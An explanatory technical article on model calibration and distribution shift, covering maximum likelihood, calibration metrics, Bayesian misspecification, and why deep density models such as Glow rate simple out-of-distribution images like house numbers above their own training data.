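# Overconfident density estimates and miscalibration in deep and Bayesian models under distribution shift: causes and remedies

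## Background: likelihood, calibration, distribution shift and misspecification

A probabilistic model attaches a probability or a range to its answers, such as a 90% chance that a photograph shows a cat, or a temperature between 18 and 22 degrees. The model is overconfident when its probabilities are more extreme, or its ranges narrower, than the observed frequencies justify. Lane (2025) notes in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that weather forecasters and statisticians have worked on the problem for about 75 years. Deep learning researchers began working on it in earnest after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found, in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, that the large image classifiers of the time were much more confident than accurate. The problem tends to get worse under distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model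 was trained on and the data it is used on.

Most of the models at issue learn by the same method, maximum likelihood, and much of the trouble can be read off its formula.

### What maximum likelihood optimises

Take a model with adjustable parameters θ. The likelihood of a parameter setting is the probability that the model, with that setting, assigns to the observed data. For continuous data it is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, which can exceed one and is not itself a probability. Maximum likelihood training picks the setting that makes the likelihood largest. For independent examples x₁, …, xₙ the likelihood is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the optimiser works on the average

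(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ; θ).

As the number of examples grows, this average approaches its expected value under the true distribution, here called q. Adding and subtracting the expectation of log q, a step that Jones, in *MLE under a misspecified model*, uses, gives

E[log p(x; θ)] = E[log q(x)] − E[log (q(x) / p(x; θ))],

where both expectations run over x drawn from q. The parameters do not appear in the first term on the right, so training cannot change it. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution lies from the true one. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Making the likelihood as large as possible is therefore the same as making the KL divergence as small as possible.

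A classifier models the probability p(y | x; θ) of a label y given an input x, and the same algebra goes through one input at a time. Write KL(x; θ) for the divergence between the true label probabilities at x and the model's. With plenty of data, training minimises

∫ q(x) KL(x; θ) dx.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, define the divergence of a conditional model this way, as an average over inputs weighted by q(x). The weight is zero where the training distribution puts no inputs, so the model can output anything there without changing the average. Two classifiers that agree on every training input and disagree wildly everywhere else therefore have the same likelihood. Which one a training run returns depends on the model family, the prior or regulariser, and the optimiser's path.

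A density must also integrate to one, so a model can add probability to one region only by removing it from another. But this constraint is weak. Suppose a model matches q exactly, except that it moves 1% of its total probability to a region where q is zero. The KL divergence rises from zero to −log 0.99, or about 0.01, however small the region is. If the region is small enough, the model's density there exceeds its density at any training example.

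The negative log-likelihood is a sound objective on the distribution it is averaged over because, as Guo and colleagues recall, only the true conditional probabilities minimise it in expectation. Real training sets are finite, though, and a flexible network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident in those answers. Some overconfidence can therefore appear before any distribution shift.

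### Calibration and its measures

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. The classifier is calibrated if, for every p, answers at confidence p are right a fraction p of the time: of 100 answers at 80%, about 80 should be correct. In a finite test set hardly any two answers share exactly the same confidence, so practitioners group them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and confidence across the bins, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

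ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|.

Suppose a classifier gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If the classifier also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 of them are right, the new bin has no gap and the ECE drops to 0.10, although the original answers are just as overconfident as before.

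The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If we score only whether the chosen answer was right, the 100 answers at 90% confidence score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. At 70% confidence, which matches their accuracy, they would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the calibration gap. The other 0.21 remains because the classifier gives the same confidence to its 70 right answers and its 30 wrong ones. With several classes, the score sums the squared differences over all of them. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) then divides this sum by the number of classes, but other researchers do not, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

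The Brier score and the log-likelihood are both proper scoring rules, which means that no forecast scores better in expectation than the true probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, derive this for the log-likelihood from Gibbs' inequality, the fact used above that KL divergence is never negative. The ECE's best-known weakness is that a model can score perfectly without telling inputs apart, which is possible because the ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, gives the example of ten pictures, showing seven cats, two dogs and a toad. A model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

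Such a model could be published without its accuracy revealing the problem, as Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*. They measured a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. On the other 40,000 images, they kept the classifier's answers, which left its accuracy unchanged, but replaced every confidence with the accuracy measured on the first 10,000.

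| Treatment of the confidences | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42% | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| One number for every answer | 85.14% | 0.18% | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Judged by accuracy and ECE alone, the useless treatment looks clearly best. Its ECE is 14 times lower than that of temperature scaling, a standard correction defined below. But both proper scores, the likelihood and the Brier score, get worse. The likelihood figure somewhat exaggerates the damage, because Chidambaram and Ge had to spread the leftover 15% evenly over the other 999 classes. Nearly all of the 1.45 comes from wrong answers, where the true class gets only a tiny share of that 15%. The Brier score is much less sensitive to this choice.

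Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin covers confidences from 80% to 100% and holds 50 answers at 82%, of which 49 are right, and 50 at 98%, of which 41 are right. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero, even though the first group is underconfident by 16 points and the second is overconfident by 16. Splitting the bin at 90% raises the ECE to 0.16. But using more bins leaves fewer answers in each, which makes each bin's accuracy noisier. A better estimator doesn't solve the problem in general either. In *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state a hardness result for the squared version of the ECE. If a model's outputs cover an interval around some confidence level c, then for any estimator there are data distributions on which the estimator's expected value misses the truth by c(1 − c)/2, or by an amount arbitrarily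 close to it. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, and a larger test set does not reduce it. These distributions are highly irregular, and Chatterjee and Barber show that estimation works well when miscalibration varies smoothly with confidence. Measuring calibration is therefore still worthwhile, but the assumptions behind an estimate should be stated.

The ECE ignores how a model divides probability among the classes below its top answer. Pavlovic describes two models that give "no creature" the same confidence for the same image but split the remainder differently between "person" and "animal". The ECE treats these outputs as identical, although the difference should matter for a self-driving car. Lane distinguishes calibration of the top answer, of each class separately, and of the whole vector of probabilities, which is the most demanding.

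A very high ECE is still a bad sign, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, but a low ECE is not enough on its own and is best reported with a proper score on the same data. A proper score is not enough on its own either. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that a complex model can reach a low loss through accuracy while its calibration stays poor.

All of these measures describe a model only on the distribution that supplied the test set, and this limit matters more here than those above.

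### Kinds of distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues distinguish covariate shift from inputs that belong to none of the classes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking input to label does not. For example, a classifier trained on upright handwritten digits may be tested on rotated ones, but a rotated 4 is still a 4. Accuracy usually falls, and confidence should fall with it so that the model stays calibrated. Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An extreme case is an input that belongs to none of the classes, such as a letter given to the digit classifier. No label is correct for such an input, so researchers cannot compute accuracy or ECE. Instead, they check whether confidence is low, or measure how well some score separates OOD inputs from in-distribution ones. They usually summarize this separation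 with the AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random in-distribution one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The rule relating inputs to labels can also change, as when a word that once indicated spam becomes common in ordinary email. We cannot detect such a change from the old data alone.

Maximum likelihood can still work well under covariate shift, despite the weight q(x) in the integral. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied the case in which some parameter setting reproduces the true rule exactly. They proved that, under regularity conditions, plain maximum likelihood on the original data is as good as any method can be on the new inputs, up to a constant factor. The excess loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, multiplied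 by a factor that measures the shift. In their linear regression example, with a single input of unit variance, moving the mean of the inputs by ten standard deviations raises this factor from 1 to 101, so reaching the same excess loss as without the shift takes roughly a hundred times as much data.

The weight does no harm in this case because the training inputs determine the parameters, and the parameters determine the predictions everywhere. Both links are needed. Ge and colleagues suggest that modern networks are large and expressive enough that their model family comes close to containing the truth. That may be so, but the proof also assumes that the training inputs determine every parameter, and a network with many more parameters than examples generally violates this assumption. A family large enough to contain the truth also contains many functions that match it on the training inputs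 but differ from it elsewhere.

### Misspecification and a straight line

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. If the inputs also shift, the guarantee no longer holds. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can then converge to the wrong answer for the new inputs, however much data it receives.

In a simple example, the truth is y = x², with x uniform between 0 and 1, and the model is a straight line plus Gaussian noise of unknown size. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line must pass through the means, 1/2 and 1/3, so it is y = x − 1/6. Its mean squared error is 1/180, so the residual standard deviation is about 0.075.

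Maximum likelihood also adopts 0.075 as the size of the noise. For a Gaussian linear model with error variance σ², the expected negative log-likelihood is

(mean squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²),

and this is smallest when σ² equals the mean squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen call the resulting model reliable: averaged over the training distribution, its own estimate of its error is correct. That holds even though the model is wrong. For the line it holds surprisingly well. A 95% range of 1.96 standard deviations on either side contains the truth for 95.8% of the inputs between 0 and 1. Anyone who checked coverage on fresh data from that interval would pass the model.

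At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The error of 2.17 is about 29 of the model's standard deviations, and under a Gaussian even a six-standard-deviation error has a probability of roughly one in a billion. At x = 1.1 the error is already 3.7 standard deviations. More data from [0, 1] will not help, since the line is already the best that such data can produce.

The standard fix for misspecification under covariate shift is to weight each training example by the ratio of its input's density in the new distribution to its density in the old one. Ge and colleagues prove that this can work where plain maximum likelihood fails, provided the ratio is bounded. At x = 2 the old distribution has density zero, so there are no training examples there to weight.

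The residuals are positive at both ends of the interval and negative in the middle, so a plot would easily reveal the curve, and a quadratic model would correctly predict 4 at x = 2. That prediction is correct only because the true function is still quadratic there. A curve that follows x² up to 1 and then stays flat fits the data equally well, and no diagnostic on [0, 1] can distinguish the two.

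### Bayes' rule and the two sources of uncertainty

Maximum likelihood returns one setting of the parameters. Bayesian inference keeps them all and weights them. It begins with a prior p(θ), a distribution over settings chosen before seeing the data, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) × Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ).

The result is the posterior. A Bayesian model predicts at a new input by averaging the predictions of all parameter settings, each weighted by its posterior density. The setting with the highest posterior density is the MAP solution, which is roughly what ordinary regularised training finds. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) explain in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* that the usual training loss with a regulariser is the negative log posterior divided by the number of examples.

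The averaging accounts for uncertainty about the parameters, which a single fit leaves out. This uncertainty is separate from any noise in the outcome at a fixed input, which more data does not remove. Following common usage, Ovadia and colleagues call the noise aleatoric uncertainty and the kind that more data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which includes parameter uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty can widen the predictions considerably away from the training inputs, which is the main reason for hoping that Bayesian models will be cautious there.

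Bayesian inference does not fix the straight line's overconfidence at x = 2. With a flat prior, the uncertainty about the line's height there has a standard deviation of about 0.39/√n. After combining this with the noise of 0.075, the error for typical samples is about 15 standard deviations with ten data points, 26 with a hundred and 29 with ten thousand. The Bayesian line is a little less overconfident when data are scarce, but becomes more overconfident as data are added.

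The reason is visible in Bayes' rule. Take two parameter settings and suppose that one lies closer to the truth in KL divergence by 0.1 per example. After n examples the data favour it by a factor of about e^(0.1n), which for n = 100 is roughly 22,000. This factor depends only on the difference between the two divergences. Both settings may be terrible. The posterior piles up around the least bad setting as fast as it would around a true one, and the maximum likelihood estimate behaves in the same way: Jones shows that under a wrong model it still settles down at the usual rate of 1/√n, around the KL-closest setting. A narrow posterior therefore indicates that the data have picked out one member of the family. It carries no information about whether the family is any good. (Even this much can fail, as Grünwald and van Ommen found in regressions where the posterior drifts away from the best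 setting.)

In their work on neural networks, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe Bayesian averaging as a soft way of selecting one model from a family that is assumed to contain the true one. If that assumption is false, they argue, even exact Bayesian averaging is not guaranteed to behave well under distribution shift.

### Tempering, temperature scaling and deep ensembles

Tempering raises the likelihood, or the whole posterior, to a power, so that the data count for more or less than Bayes' rule prescribes. A power below one flattens the distribution and slows the posterior's concentration as data accumulate, while a power above one speeds it up.

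Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's raw scores by a single number T, which the practitioner fits on held-out data. This does not change the ranking of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data come from the same distribution as the data the classifier will be used on.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately from different random initializations. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended training five networks, each on the full dataset, and argued that a combination of models can outperform any one of them when the true distribution lies outside the model family.

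The word "temperature" is used in two of these methods, and papers differ on whether they report it or its inverse. Here, the power equals 1/T. A posterior is called cold when T is below 1, which makes it sharper than Bayes' rule gives, and warm when T is above 1, which makes it flatter. Wenzel and colleagues explain that setting T = 1/10 is equivalent to counting every observation ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power. Grünwald and van Ommen apply their power, which they call the learning rate η, to the likelihood alone, so η = 1/T. With the usual Gaussian prior, according to *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), tempering the likelihood alone differs from tempering the whole posterior only by a change in the prior's variance.

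Temperature scaling applies the same arithmetic to a network's class probabilities. Dividing the scores by T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one, without changing the network's parameters. With two classes, T = 2 turns 90% into 75%. In the earlier example, lowering the 90% confidence to match the 70% accuracy would take a T of about 2.6.

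## An image density model that rates house numbers above its own training images

A density model assigns a density to any input, so one simple safeguard for a classifier is to train a density model on the same inputs and refuse to classify anything that gets a low density. The idea dates back at least to 1994. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether this would work with modern image models. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. Glow assigned the house numbers a higher density than its training photographs.

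### How a flow computes a density

Glow is a normalizing flow, an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. The flow treats z as a sample from a simple distribution p_z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles all distances in one dimension, an interval of width 0.1 around x becomes an interval of width 0.2 around z. Both intervals have the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. Training therefore favours stretching, but stretching also pushes z away from the centre, which lowers the first term.

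Researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image, with each value measured on the usual scale of 256 levels. Lower scores mean higher density. A model that spread its probability evenly over all possible images would score 8 on each one.

| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training images | 3.39 | 2.90 |
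| Test images from the same dataset | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Images from another dataset | 2.39 (SVHN) | 1.83 (MNIST) |
| A single constant colour | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Random pixels | 15.77 | 8.69 |

The right-hand column shows the same result on a second pair of datasets, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Both models correctly give random pixels a very low density, but they give their highest density to a blank image.

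A gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image, because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. Going by average log densities, the model assigns a house number about 10^994 times the density of a CIFAR-10 test image. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the corresponding factor is about 10^265.

The density is therefore much worse than guessing at detecting images from a different dataset. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, measured an AUROC of 0.063 for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, which means that the house number had the higher density in about 94% of random pairs of one CIFAR-10 image and one SVHN image.

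### Checks on the result

Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution had shifted towards higher density, so the higher average was not due to a few outliers. Nalisnick and colleagues also found the effect in PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, and in a variational autoencoder, which passes images through a compressed code. Glow models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) or on ImageNet photographs also gave SVHN a higher density than their own data.

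SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the Gaussian term, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. This suggested that the volume term was responsible, so the researchers built a version of Glow in which that term is the same for every image. It still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to the CIFAR-10 training images. Early stopping would not have helped, because SVHN had higher likelihoods throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, as in a deep ensemble, left the gap almost unchanged.

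The effect disappears when the datasets swap roles. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower density than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower density than MNIST. Kamkari and colleagues measured a near-perfect AUROC of 0.987 for the SVHN-trained flow. The simpler images thus get the higher density whichever set the model trained on. A good explanation has to account for this direction and for why samples from a CIFAR-trained flow never show house numbers.

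### Variance and entropy

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed an explanation for constant-volume flows. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around the mean image x₀ and assumed that both datasets share that mean, which is roughly true of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The difference between the average log densities is then

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where ∇² log p is the curvature of the log density and each Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix. With a Gaussian p_z the curvature term is negative. The difference in variance is negative too, because SVHN varies less in all three colour channels: summed over pixels, its variances are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The product is positive whatever the flow's parameters, so SVHN gets the higher density. On this account SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller spread. The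 account also predicts that pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raises density, and it did for both datasets.

The approximation is crude, as its inventors acknowledged, and it fails a later test. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, with a standard deviation of about 0.0064 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 levels. (The paper gives 0.0064 as the variance, but its reported pixel variances fit only if this is the standard deviation.) The noise raised SVHN's pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so the ranking should have stayed the same. Instead, the model rated the noisy house numbers below the CIFAR-10 images. The test used an ordinary Glow and the derivation covers only constant-volume flows, so the result does not refute the derivation, but it does mean that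 variance cannot explain the original result.

Entropy does better. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from the decomposition behind maximum likelihood and apply it to a dataset Q that the model has not seen:

average of −log p over Q = H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ model).

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, a measure of how unpredictable its images are. Training cannot change this term, but it affects comparisons between datasets. If Q is much more predictable than the training data, its images can have a higher density even though the model fits Q worse.

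This fits the noise test. The Gaussian noise that Lu and colleagues added has an entropy of about 2.8 bits per pixel value on its own, so no model could average less than that on the noisy images. The clean images scored 2.39. Entropy also explains the scores of the blank images, which are as predictable as an image can be, and the direction of the effect.

Glow's scores bound the two terms, entropy and KL divergence. A Glow trained on SVHN scores 2.06 bits per dimension on SVHN test images, so the entropy of SVHN is at most 2.06. The CIFAR-trained Glow scores 2.39 on the same images, and at least 0.33 of that must be KL divergence, or about 1,020 bits per image. The CIFAR-trained model therefore fits house numbers badly, but the raw density combines this misfit with how predictable the images are.

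Still, the decomposition is an identity that holds for any model, so it does not explain why the divergence is only a third of a bit per dimension rather than ten bits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that if a model matched CIFAR-10 perfectly and house numbers lay entirely outside that distribution, the divergence would be infinite and the density zero. Nobody observes this, so poor fit may be part of the cause.

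### High density with almost no probability

If house numbers have such a high density, why does the model never generate one? The answer is that probability is density times volume. A standard Gaussian in D dimensions has the log density

log p(x) = −(D/2) log 2π − |x|²/2.

At the mean, |x|² is zero. For a random sample it is a sum of D squared standard normal numbers, so it is close to D. The log density is therefore higher at the mean than at a typical sample by about D/2, or half a nat (0.72 bits) per dimension. With 3,072 dimensions, the mean is about 10^667 times as dense. But samples lie in a thin shell about 55.4 from the mean, give or take 0.7 or so, and fewer than one in 10^424 falls within half that distance. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) cite the general result, the Gaussian annulus theorem, in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. The model in this example has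 no error, because it is exactly the true distribution.

Similarly, sampling from the CIFAR-trained model will practically never produce a house number. If we treat all house-number images as equally likely, which is a rough approximation, the 1,020 bits of misfit mean that the model gives the whole set a total probability of at most about 2^−1020, or 10^−307.

The typical-set hypothesis extends the Gaussian example to the whole phenomenon. For a distribution with entropy H, the typical set contains the sequences of n independent draws whose average −log p is within a small ε of H. For large n, nearly every sequence drawn is in this set, but the most probable sequence usually is not. If the hypothesis is right, house numbers are to CIFAR-10 roughly what the mean is to the Gaussian, and a detector should flag densities that are too high as well as too low. The analogy is loose because an image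 is one draw and its pixels are not independent.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, think the hypothesis is implausible. It requires the true CIFAR-10 distribution to include house numbers at a high density but with a total probability so small that they would not expect to draw one even in infinitely many samples. If the two distributions did overlap, no detector could separate them perfectly, and a wrong model could outperform the right one. They demonstrated this by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and partly training a second Glow on its samples. The second model fitted those samples worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but separated them from celebrity faces slightly better (an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96).

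They also object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. For a long sequence of coin tosses, each with a 75% chance of heads, the typical set contains sequences with about 75% heads but leaves out the most probable sequence, which is all heads. Replacing one typical sequence with all heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to prefer the typical set.

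Zhang and colleagues believe the distributions are disjoint, but admit that no one can test whether they overlap. Le Lan and Dinh are less sure, because adding even the slightest Gaussian noise would make them overlap, and intuitions about high-dimensional space have been wrong before. Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues.

If the true density of house numbers is zero, the model has made an estimation error. Maximum likelihood barely penalises a model for moving a little probability to a small region that contains no data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and the model moves one ten-thousandth of its probability to 100 images outside that set. Each of those 100 then gets slightly more probability than any of the million, yet the average loss rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8156.

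Kamkari and colleagues describe this geometrically. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it and stay among images of the same kind, and it is lower for simpler images. Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The main component has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third. The other component has only a share δ of the probability, with width σ in one direction and ε in two. Each component's density at the centre is proportional to its share divided by the product of its widths, so the small component is denser by a factor of about δσ/ε. If δ is one in a million and ε is one ten-millionth of σ, the small component is ten times as dense but produces only one sample in a million. Each additional direction in which the small component is thin and the main one is wide multiplies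 the factor by σ/ε again. With thousands of dimensions, a component can have an enormous density but far too little probability to appear in samples.

This explains the direction of the effect well. If the model assigned high density to a foreign dataset with more intrinsic dimensions than its training data, that density would cover a large volume and add up to a substantial probability. The model would then generate such images and lose likelihood on its training data. It can assign high density to a dataset with fewer intrinsic dimensions without this loss, because that dataset takes up little volume.

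Kamkari and colleagues reject Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis of poor fit because they found that flows give even their own samples a lower density than simpler images from other datasets. This finding shows that the gap is more than a mismatch between the model and the test set. But it hardly counts against an error confined to a region of tiny volume, which Zhang and colleagues describe and the geometric account also assumes, so the two sides disagree less than they suggest. Neither account explains why the error falls on house numbers rather than on other regions of tiny volume in the space of images.

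### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

The training objective does not determine the density a model assigns to images outside its training set. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) proved that for any bounded density, any finite training set and any finite list of other images, a second density exists that matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the others. The architecture and the training procedure must therefore determine which density the model learns.

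Glow and similar flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, leaves one part unchanged, and transforms the other:

new value = (old value + t) × exp(s).

A neural network computes the shift t and the scale s from the unchanged part. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the volume term, so large scales raise the density. But a large scale also magnifies what remains after the shift and pushes z away from the centre, which lowers the density. A large s therefore gives a net increase only where −t accurately predicts the old value, so an image gets a high density when the network can predict its hidden pixels from the visible ones.

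In many flows, visible and hidden pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the simplest way to predict a hidden pixel is to assume it resembles its neighbours. This works for nearly any natural image. Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the predictions of a flow trained on ImageNet and found them as accurate on celebrity faces, which the flow had not seen, as on ImageNet images. The scales were largest in flat patches of a single colour, and simple images have more of these patches.

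Hiding half of the image did not solve the problem. A flow trained on clothing could still reconstruct the hidden half of a handwritten digit, which is impossible from the other half alone. The first layer had encoded information about one half of the image in the other, and the next layer decoded it. Lack of capacity does not explain the failure, since a flow can separate two datasets if its training explicitly raises the density of one and lowers that of the other.

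Later measurements support this account. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's density for CIFAR-10 images had a rank correlation of 0.9975 with the volume term and only 0.588 with the Gaussian term. The mechanism can also work in a constant-volume flow, which has no variable scales, because an accurate prediction leaves a small remainder and so moves z towards the centre. It might also extend to PixelCNN, which has no coupling layers but also predicts pixels from nearby ones. Kirichenko and colleagues studied only flows with coupling layers, and the extension to other models was a hypothesis in 2020.

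### A perfect density would not settle the matter

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density would be an unreliable guide to whether an input is anomalous even if a model learned the data distribution perfectly, because density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that points near 1 have the highest density. If we record x² instead, the density is 1 everywhere. If we record x⁴, the density is 1/(2x²), which is highest near 0. Recording x⁴ therefore reverses the original ranking, even though it contains the same information as x.

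They prove a general version. If the true density is positive everywhere, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible change of coordinates that makes the density equal to the score at every point. Someone could therefore impose nearly any ranking without touching the data. Pixel values are themselves only one way to record a scene, and they depend on the camera and the processing. Typical sets do not escape the problem, since their definition uses the density too. (A ratio of two densities does escape, because the stretching factor cancels, and some of the corrected scores rely on this.)

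Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so a perfect model would still detect images outside the true distribution. This is correct but helps only if the distributions do not overlap. A more serious limitation is that the theorem does not predict the direction of the error. It shows that some coordinates would make density misleading, but with ordinary pixels the error consistently favours simple images.

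Zhang and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every detector. A detector reduces an image to a score and flags it if the score falls in some range. Many different images usually share a score, so one can construct a second distribution with a different mix of images but the same distribution of scores. The detector flags images from both at the same rate, so it can't tell them apart better than chance. For example, if a two-dimensional Gaussian is scored by its log density, one can move each sample to the diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The new data all lie on a line, but their densities under the original Gaussian are distributed just as before.

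House numbers may still be detectable. The proof implies only that a detector that works on them must fail on something else, so a claim to detect foreign images is incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

### Diffusion models, and training on a single image

By 2024 researchers had found the same pattern in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. A diffusion model can also run as a continuous flow, so a version of the change-of-variables formula gives its density. Kamkari and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 against SVHN for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, almost the same as for their flow.

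Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which a diffusion model assigns the highest density. They paused sampling at a chosen noise level, then finished it without the random part of each step. This produced blank images from heavy noise, cartoon-like drawings from moderate noise, and blurry pictures from light noise. The training data contained no cartoons. In their CIFAR-10 test, none of 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same noisy starting point had a higher density than the image their method found.

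They also blurred photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the density, and stronger blurring raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the log density had a 97% correlation with the image's information content, measured by compressed file size. This correlation probably overstates the strength of the relationship somewhat, because six-sevenths of the images were deliberately blurred, some very heavily, which widened the range of values.

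In April 2026, Lu and colleagues showed that the pattern also exists within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, correlated 0.75 with iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels one after another, and 0.89 with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. All three gave simpler images higher density. Simplicity, measured by how small each image's JPEG file is, correlated 0.90 with density under PixelCNN++, 0.76 under the diffusion model and 0.73 under iGPT. Glow's ranking also runs from smooth images to cluttered ones.

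The comparison included I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that produce image features rather than densities. Lu and colleagues derived a density-like score for each from how strongly its features respond to small changes in the image. I-JEPA's score followed the pattern, with a correlation of 0.58 with JPEG simplicity. DINOv2's score was nearly uncorrelated with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT (−0.05, −0.07 and −0.02). Lu and colleagues suspect this is because CIFAR-10's tiny images were enlarged to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 expects. On ImageNet photographs, DINOv2 also followed the pattern. Its scores and those of I-JEPA and the diffusion model correlated with one another at 0.54 to 0.57, and with JPEG simplicity at 0.51 to 0.66.

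Perhaps the models rank simple images first because their training sets contain many simple images. To test this, Lu and colleagues retrained three of the models on only the lowest-density tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which are the most complex. They then trained each model on only the single lowest-density image, which was the same for all three. The table gives the correlation of each new ranking with that of the fully trained model. Where it shows two figures, they come from two points in training.

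| Model | Trained on the most complex 10% | Trained on one complex image | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Glow | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.89 and 0.84 | 0.48 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.91 and 0.98 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.02 |

After training on one cluttered picture, iGPT and Glow still gave the highest density to simple images they had not been trained on. PixelCNN++ instead ranked images by their superficial resemblance to the training picture, and Lu and colleagues suspect it had overfitted to that picture's colours and textures. They did not retrain the diffusion model.

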